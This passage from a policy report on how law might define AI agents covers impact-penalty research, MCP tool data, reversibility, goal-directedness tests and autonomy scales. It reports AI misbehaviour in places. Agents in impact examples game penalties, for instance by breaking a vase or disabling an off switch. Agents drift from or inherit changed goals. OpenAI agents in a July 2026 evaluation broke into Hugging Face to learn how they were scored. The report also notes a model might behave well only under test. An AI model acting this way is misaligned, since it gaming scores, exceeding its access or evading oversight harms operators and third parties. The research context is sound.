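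Separating the agent's effects from everyone else's requires a baseline of what would have happened without the agent. AI safety researchers worked on this problem before language-model agents became common, while trying to train agents to complete tasks without unnecessary side effects. They proposed "impact measures", formulas that subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions change too much.

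Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measured impact by the situations that an agent can no longer bring about. Their penalty is:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If the quickest route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually just below 1. If there is no route, R is 0. Where chance affects the route, R is an average. The "max" means only losses of reachability count. The agent's reward at each step is its reward for the task minus β × d, and a larger β makes the agent more cautious.

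Suppose the world has four possible states, defined by a customer record, which either exists or is permanently deleted, and a setting, which is on or off. In the baseline, the record exists and the setting is off. Each change takes one step, and γ is 0.9. Switching the setting on makes two of the four states slightly harder to reach, which gives a penalty of about 0.05. Deleting the record makes two states permanently unreachable, which gives a penalty of about 0.48. The penalty for the irreversible change is about ten times larger, although nothing in the formula specifies that records matter more than settings.

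The choice of b causes most of the problems. If b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it isn't causing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. Once eaten, the sushi can't be restored, so the agent may take it off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

An inaction baseline avoids this by setting b to the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. In another of their examples, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

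Krakovna and colleagues addressed this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Doing nothing now leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020), describes a drawback. Suppose an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open, so the baseline gives the agent no reason to close it.

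Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) used a similar step-by-step comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, but replaced the list of possible states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In this formula, a is the action being considered and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The agent's reward is its reward for the task minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. As with β, a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The scale normalises the penalty and could be, for example, the total of the Q values after doing nothing. If deleting the record lowered the value of one goal from 8 to 0 and left another at 5, the penalty would be 8, or about 0.62 after dividing by a scale of 13 (8 + 5).

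The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a formula that counted only losses could fail to count this gain.

The method has known failures. Doing nothing isn't always neutral, for example when driving a car at speed. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the damage, leaving its own abilities, and therefore its penalty, unchanged. The formula also measures only the agent's abilities, not other people's. If a booking agent buys the last seat on a flight, its own abilities may barely change, even though a family who needed that seat can't travel.

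Later research made the method more practical. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife, a game with far more possible states than the earlier examples. A single randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects while the agent still completed its tasks. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the field in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and still treated the choice of baseline as an open design problem.

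Nobody could write these formulas directly into a law, because they require a model of everything that might happen, but the baseline problem would still arise in court. If an agent cancels a reservation that the airline was about to cancel anyway, the outcome differs from the starting state but is almost the same as if the agent had done nothing. A statute that refers to "changes" without naming a baseline leaves the judge to choose one.

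### What public tools can do

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has used NIST's tool categories to measure how common action tools are. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly modify something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

Stein collected MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. He removed duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that weren't servers, which left 19,388 of 73,338 candidates, with 177,436 tools between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, categorized each tool from its description. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled a sample of 100 and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

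About half of the published tools were perception tools and 36% were action tools, but action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers able to make payments was still small, but it grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

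*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites this shift as a reason to examine whether applications ask for approval before they run a tool. But the percentages measure downloads, and a developer may install a server and never use it. The downloads cover only 3,854 of the servers, and Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads files and another that edits them, both count equally even if the agent only reads. The data also exclude private tools inside companies.

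"Action" also covers more than lasting outside change. It includes logging in to a website and running code in a sandbox, which may leave nothing behind. An agent that uses a browser only to read the news is still using an action tool. But NIST's scheme puts an agent's memory under reasoning, so the invented booking run would contain 34 perception calls, three reasoning calls and three action calls. Those three action calls are the same three effects that the working rule identifies.

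The trend is probably real, since a change from 27% to 65% is too large for a few misclassified tools to explain. The trend also makes effects harder to classify. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious effect, but a browser tool may read a page on one call and sign a contract on the next. Stein suggests that future studies should separate actions by how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes a similar limit in Stein's data, which use only broad fields of work because finer matches between tools and occupations were less reliable.

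### Undoing an action

Whether an agent's action is reversible usually depends on where it acts. If an agent overwrites a file, recovering the old contents is easy when the storage system keeps old versions and may be impossible when it doesn't. Fielding and colleagues describe a version control program that loses its connection halfway through a change. The program can check which changes went through, reverse or repair the incomplete ones, and try again.

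The Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels don't record whether someone can undo an action. The destructive hint only separates destroying from adding. Deleting a file from a folder with nightly backups is destructive but reversible. An email to a customer only adds something, but the sender can't undo it once the customer has read it. The MCP post advises developers to turn the destructive hint off for tools that only add, so an application that warned users only about destructive tools could send the email, or buy a ticket, without a warning.

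Cancelling a purchase is a second action that offsets the first without fully undoing it. If an agent cancels a plane ticket, the airline may keep a fee, and another traveller who wanted the seat may have already booked elsewhere. There are fewer ways to reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Among past accidents, Stein lists agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A company with a good backup can restore a deleted database, but it cannot make the exposed records private again.

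There is little evidence on how often companies can reverse their agents' actions. NIST gave commenters with limited time a short list of questions to answer first, including one about undoing agents' actions. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists monitoring with rollback among commenters' most repeated requests. This suggests that the feature isn't yet standard, though it doesn't show how many companies already have it.

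For now, a drafter who wants stricter rules for irreversible actions can't rely on a tool's type or label. The company running the agent would have to list the systems the agent can write to and, for each one, record whether old versions exist, how long they last and who can restore them.

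## Can agents be defined by their goals?

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines agents partly by a goal, an approach much older than language models. In the 1990s, computer scientists argued about which programs counted as agents, and most of their answers mentioned goals.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak and a strong notion of agency in *Intelligent Agents* (1995). Under the weak notion, an agent runs without direct human intervention, interacts with other agents or people, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The strong notion adds that designers describe or build the system using concepts usually applied to people, such as beliefs and intentions.

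Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1996), in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because the cheques it prints don't normally change its next input. A thermostat does, which Franklin and Graesser accepted. The nightly script is harder to classify. Its deletions change the list of files it reads the next night, but it runs once a night and stops, and it is doubtful that it has an agenda.

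Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 1995, defines an agent more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A narrower type, the goal-based agent, has a description of desirable situations and picks actions that will lead to them, while a "simple reflex" agent only follows rules of the form "if this, do that". *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) sums up the tradition that grew around the book by describing an intelligent agent as one that acts effectively and purposefully to achieve goals, but it also notes that in the most basic sense anything that does anything is an agent.

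None of these definitions explains how to tell whether a system has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an answer in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In principle, we can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but neither method is practical for a strong program. It works much better to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that a system has goals if the stance predicts its behaviour well. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds no predictive power, because we already expect it to stay there.

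On this view, a machine has goals if attributing them to it helps predict its behavior, whether or not it has inner experiences. The thermostat is a hard case because saying "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behavior very well, but so does its wiring diagram.

### Would the system have acted differently?

A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water as well as a device built for the purpose. To exclude the rock, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, but a company that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

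Kenton and colleagues illustrate their experimental test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 30%.

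The experimenter now changes how actions lead to outcomes and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, choosing left has the 70% chance of getting it. If the cheese stays on the right but the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left is also better. A mouse that switches to left in both cases is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads.

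Further experiments distinguish what the mouse values from what it merely uses. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, a mouse that was acting for the sake of the outcome has no reason to adapt.

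An installed thermostat fails the test. If an engineer converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They make the same distinction for many systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the finished program usually doesn't, because its decision rule is fixed.

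A language-model agent can be frozen in this sense and still adapt, because it reads a description of its tools at the start of each task. If an airline swapped the functions of its "book" and "cancel" tools and updated the descriptions, a competent booking agent would presumably call "cancel" to book a ticket. If the airline left the old descriptions in place, the agent might cancel a ticket before noticing the change. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends partly on what the tester tells it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal paper, quotes a similar requirement from Miehling and colleagues and gives their reason, which is that a system unable to adapt when its actions start having different results couldn't keep up goal-directed behaviour over time.

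The causal test can detect when a system changes a user's mind, an influence that NIST's effects test seems to leave out. Kenton and colleagues consider a content recommendation system whose designers reward it for predicted clicks instead of real ones, hoping this removes any incentive to manipulate people. They ask whether the system would recommend different content if people's opinions responded differently to what they saw. It would if the designers fitted the click predictor to past users' behaviour, and in that case the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

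The method has limits that matter for law. Its results depend on which variables the tester includes, so if the tester leaves out the true goal, a means to that goal can look like the goal itself. The method also treats a person and a robot as a single agent when both pursue exactly the same outcome.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, which is higher the better a goal predicts what a system does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For one decision, the formula is:

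MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

Here d is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. π_β(d) is the probability of that action according to a model of something pursuing the goal, and it is proportional to exp(β × the expected value of d for the goal). When β is 0, the model chooses at random. As β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. The "max" selects the β that best fits the system, so a system that pursues the goal imperfectly can still score above zero. For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues add up the terms.

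Their example is another mouse, this time without ice, which sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives this move a probability of 80%. The model's average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while random guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

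By the same arithmetic, if the goal is to keep a room at the chosen temperature, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores 0.69 per decision, or 69 over 100 decisions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that longer problems allow higher scores because they offer more evidence. A legal threshold would have to correct for length, or a thermostat left running long enough would outscore a brilliant chess program. The two formal definitions also disagree about a finished thermostat, which is highly goal-directed on this measure but isn't an agent on Kenton and colleagues' test.

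A system scores zero for a goal it can't affect and low for an easy one. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four in a small simulated world with a cliff, a perfect player's score fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway. The choice of variables is a problem here too. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed towards performing its own actions, so scoring a language model by the text it produces would be pointless. Calculating the score also requires access to the environment to try out other ways of behaving, and may be impractical for large systems.

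### Experiments on language models

A weak score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm. Its score is the 2 cm it gained over random choices divided by the 3 cm it could have gained, or 0.67. A model that is poor at measuring can still score 1 with a mediocre tower if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

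Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the exact heights, work out how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
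- **Plan and execute:** solve the same puzzle and then build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers tested each ability separately and used the results to simulate how well each model could have done on the whole task. The eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring.

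Every model put less effort into measuring when it was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, taking fewer measurements per block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap.

All eight models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the problem of interpreting such scores remains. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring could be neglecting the goal in its prompt or pursuing another goal from its training.

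Agents can also drift from their goals during a long task. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of this "goal drift" with more than 100,000 tokens of accumulated text, roughly the length of a novel. All the tested agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure towards a competing goal, though some drifted much less than others. By March 2026, agents had become better at keeping to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents managing a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit, even under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work may therefore adopt its changed goal too.

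*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both a model's moves and its internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with anything from no walls to a full maze and the whole grid visible. It chose the best available move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

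Then Arghal and colleagues added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. An observer who saw only those runs might reasonably conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals.

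They trained a second, small program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. In those cases, the model seems to have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. This evidence is only correlational, because altering the internal activity in a single layer didn't reliably change the model's moves.

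### Goals in international standards

The 2022 standard ISO/IEC 22989, the main international vocabulary for AI, defines an AI agent partly by its goals. *Agentic AI*, a specification from oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, reports that the definition covers any automated system that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. The wording doesn't require a language model, tools or any lasting effect. A thermostat seems to qualify unless "its goals" excludes a temperature that someone else set.

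A draft amendment on generative AI went to a vote between August and November 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) would add definitions of terms such as "foundation model", "prompt" and "retrieval-augmented generation system", but not of "AI agent". ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) gives March 17, 2027 as the publication date for the European version. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, but DIN's *Information technology*, the German standards body's entry for the project, doesn't give the amendment's subject.

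The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) takes a different approach by surveying existing definitions. It identifies the features they mention most often, compares how sources describe those features, and matches them to parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data-protection authority CNIL, identifies around ten proposed definitions. That is a small sample, and a feature's popularity doesn't show that it would work well in a statute.

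The OECD concludes that "AI agents" and "agentic AI" share a core of autonomy, goals, and the ability to perceive and act, but aren't interchangeable. AI agents use tools as needed to achieve specific goals and adapt to changing circumstances. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex objectives and work on them for long periods with little supervision. Under these descriptions, the single agent that booked Mia Li's flight is an AI agent but not agentic AI, so a law that used "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense would not cover it.

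A goal requirement also does little to separate agents from other AI. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Nannini and colleagues, defines an AI system as one that works from its input towards "explicit or implicit objectives". This wording is close to the OECD's, which California has also borrowed. A spam filter has an objective in this sense. If every AI system has an objective, a definition of agents has to distinguish them by some other property.

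### Could an inspector apply the test?

An inspector who wants to know an agent's goal can start by reading its instructions. A booking agent's prompt, for example, might tell it to find the cheapest suitable flight. The prompt is easy to check, but it shows only what somebody asked for. The experiments with blocks and keys show that a model may pursue an assigned goal with less than full effort or pursue something else.

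The same behaviour can be consistent with more than one goal. If the agent keeps recommending an airline whose flights are usually the cheapest and which also pays the booking company the highest commission, its goal could be to find low fares or to earn commission. The inspector could apply Kenton and colleagues' idea in a test environment by raising another airline's commission, leaving all the fares unchanged, and seeing whether the recommendations change. This is a practical way to check a particular suspicion, but the company must let the inspector run the system. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with bad goals might behave well in a test when that serves those goals.

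It may be impossible, even in principle, to identify an agent's goal without a hypothesis to start from. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and the run fits all three. Adding a second mouse makes the goal harder to identify. If one mouse watches the other before moving, each one's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do, and the number of cases to calculate grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Booking agents that negotiate with airlines' sales agents would present the same difficulty.

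This argument doesn't seem to rule out every legal use of goals, since courts routinely infer people's intentions from behaviour and accept that the result is a judgement. It is a better objection to using goals to decide which products a regulation covers. A company needs to know this before it launches a product, and two competent experts could choose different variables and give it different answers.

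### Whose goal is it?

The standards also differ on whose goals an agent pursues. ISO/IEC refers to the agent's own goals. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, says agents usually work towards a goal the user has defined. In the airline example, the traveller wants a low fare, the booking company wants its commission, and the model may have picked up tendencies in training that neither of them chose.

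A statute that covered only systems pursuing the user's goal could miss systems that secretly served the company's interests or had drifted from their instructions, which are the ones a regulator would most want to cover. If the statute instead required the system to have goals of its own, a company could argue that its software has none and only follows instructions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that a definition based on the wrong features can place liability on parties who don't control the risks. A drafter could avoid most of these problems by writing "objectives, whoever sets them". The AI Act's wording is already close to this, because it doesn't specify whose objectives they are.

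### Harmless players and harmful scripts

Even with that repair, whether a system has goals is a poor predictor of whether it can do harm. A chess engine pursues a goal when it searches for good moves, but it can do little harm on a computer with no network connection. A nightly script with a typo in its folder name can delete three years of a company's invoices without pursuing any goal.

| System | Agent under the ISO/IEC wording? | Agent under the causal test, once built? | Can it change external state? |
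|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Probably | No | Yes |
| Nightly script | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | Probably | No |
| Travel-booking agent | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The chess engine passes the causal test because it would choose different moves if a programmer gave it a new rule for how knights move. The script fails because it would run the same commands whatever their effects. A rule based on this test would cover the engine, which can hurt nobody, and miss the script that destroyed the invoices. In Schauer's terms, the rule would be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive for the purpose of preventing data loss. MacDermott and colleagues' measure could include the script, since a goal of removing old files predicts its behaviour perfectly, but then almost any reliable program would qualify.

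Defenders of goal-based definitions can reasonably reply that the script's fault is visible to anyone who reads its few lines, whereas a system that pursues a goal can find routes that nobody wrote down. The agent in Anthropic's example used a calendar to pass on a message, and a list of messaging tools would not have included the calendar. Someone who knew the agent's goal, however, might have expected it to look for another channel. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes the general point that if an agent acts as if it has a certain goal, we can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in untested situations. The paper also derives limits on how far such predictions can go when they rest on behaviour alone.

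A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites a newspaper report from that month about a rogue OpenAI agent as an example of behaviour that would be criminal in a human. The outside evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That motive makes sense of a break-in that would look bizarre from a list of actions alone, but METR identified it after the attack.

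The reply is a convincing argument that knowing a system's goal is useful. It supports a goal-based definition less well, because such a definition usually requires only that a system have some goal. The chess engine and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all pursue objectives, but we can't predict anything about them from that fact unless we also know what their objectives are.

Some proposals for governing agents directly need the same detail. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law could deter AI agents themselves with sanctions that impede their goals, because a competent agent would then refrain from the forbidden act. To design such a sanction, a court would have to know the particular agent's goal and tell that agent apart from others, and the goal would have to stay the same long enough for the threat to work.

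## Can agents be defined by how much autonomy they have?

Autonomy seems more practical to regulate than goals, because an inspector who can't work out an agent's goal can still count how often it stops to ask someone a question. Several groups of researchers have developed scales of autonomy. These scales measure different things, and they are more useful for ranking agents than for deciding which systems count as agents.

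Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The usual model today is SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard on driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 a single automated system helps. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the driver needn't intervene in those conditions, and at level 5 the car drives itself in any conditions.

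The comparison with agents fails in two ways. Every car on the scale does the same job on the same roads, so a regulator can infer a good deal about the danger from its level. But of two agents at the same level, one might be tidying a spreadsheet while the other moves a company's money. Taking over from an agent is also harder. A driver who grabs the wheel can see the road, but a programmer who interrupts an agent after 200 file edits must first find out what it has done.

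### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

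- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and opens the browser. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and proposes code, but carries out nothing until the user approves.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, and asks which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking control.
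- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments, and contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached a consequential step.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, who receives a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

The boundaries between levels are not sharp. The agent that booked Mia Li's flight could reasonably be placed at level 3 or level 4, because it consulted her about dates and cabin class and then asked her to approve a complete payment plan.

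Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its "agency", the range of things it can intentionally do, including with its tools. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unattended in the background all day.

This separation is sensible, but it means that autonomy alone can't identify agents. Nobody confirms the nightly script's deletions, so its owner is an observer and the script would rank at the top of the scale. Feng and colleagues' definition excludes the script only by requiring an agent to include at least one AI model. They also count a tool that suggests code as a level 1 agent, the lowest level, although it does nothing on its own.

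Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever made the request, which may be another AI. A sub-agent that asks a supervising agent before every step therefore has low autonomy on their scale, even if no person is watching either of them. A rule that copied the scale to secure human oversight would have to require that the user be human.

### Control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its five levels on the software rather than the user. At higher levels, the model controls more of what the program does and people control less.

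| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which of the developers' branches the program follows | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
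| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give systems more control. Language models make mistakes at every level of autonomy, but the consequences differ. A simple processor produces a wrong sentence, a model that calls tools can choose the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent one error leads to another. They conclude that nobody should develop agents at the highest level of autonomy, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Their argument draws on research, product descriptions and news reports, and is based on how errors could spread rather than on a count of accidents.

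A coding agent with command-line access ranks very differently on the two scales. If the programmer must approve every command, the agent belongs near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. In Mitchell and colleagues' table it belongs at the top, because it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues might count the approval step as a constraint, since their text reserves the top level for code "beyond predefined constraints". But then the agent's level depends on its constraints, which are missing from the table.

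Even "fully autonomous" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of these scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but on a literal reading of Mitchell and colleagues' table, programmers use them every day. The survey also describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, where level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and the system helps only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A statute that said "level 3 or above" would need to name the scale it was using.

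### Four dimensions, one of them close to an effects test

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a single scale leaves out too much. They describe agents along four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At 1 a system can do one automated task, and at 3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At 5 nobody oversees it.
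- Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly to goals that it generates for itself.
- Generality runs from one specialty, such as a board game, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

The autonomy levels are adapted from the driving scale, and some of the wording doesn't suit chatbots. At level 2, the person "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time". ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, is placed at this level because people had to start its tasks and check its answers, but it is unclear what taking control of a chatbot halfway through an answer would involve.

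Efficacy, a system's ability to influence its environment, is close to the test that NIST used in January. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something with no such ability is not an agent, and they grade the rest by both the size of their effects and the environment in which those effects occur. In a "mediated" environment, a system affects the world only through people who act on its output.

| Size of effects | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
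|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The top row matches NIST's scope sentence, since a system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. The score also depends on how long effects last, because minor effects are typically temporary and intermediate ones persist.

The match isn't exact. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide, whereas NIST excluded ordinary chatbots. A thermostat would score 3 for its small effects on a physical room, which is higher than ChatGPT-3.5 and the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) with tools.

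The matrix also has no column for digital records. An agent that writes a reservation into an airline's database needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated column and note that it can also act more directly through other software. Those direct changes are most of what matters for a booking or coding agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and suggest that later versions could add speed, scale and reversibility.

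The worked profiles are a good argument for scoring the dimensions separately. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on both. A rule based only on autonomy would treat AlphaGo the same as Claude with tools, which can operate a computer.

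### Reading the code or watching the agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the part of the scaffolding that decides when the model runs and when a person steps in. The method scores two attributes, impact and oversight, and the paper demonstrates it on applications built with AutoGen, an agent framework. An inspector doesn't have to run the agent, which saves money and avoids the danger of a live test. Because impact is one of the two attributes, this measure of autonomy depends partly on the agent's effects.

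Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first check, but point out that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact in practice. For example, code may require approval without showing whether anyone reads the request. They suggest an "assisted evaluation" instead. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without human help, and rates it level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it falls short, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes.

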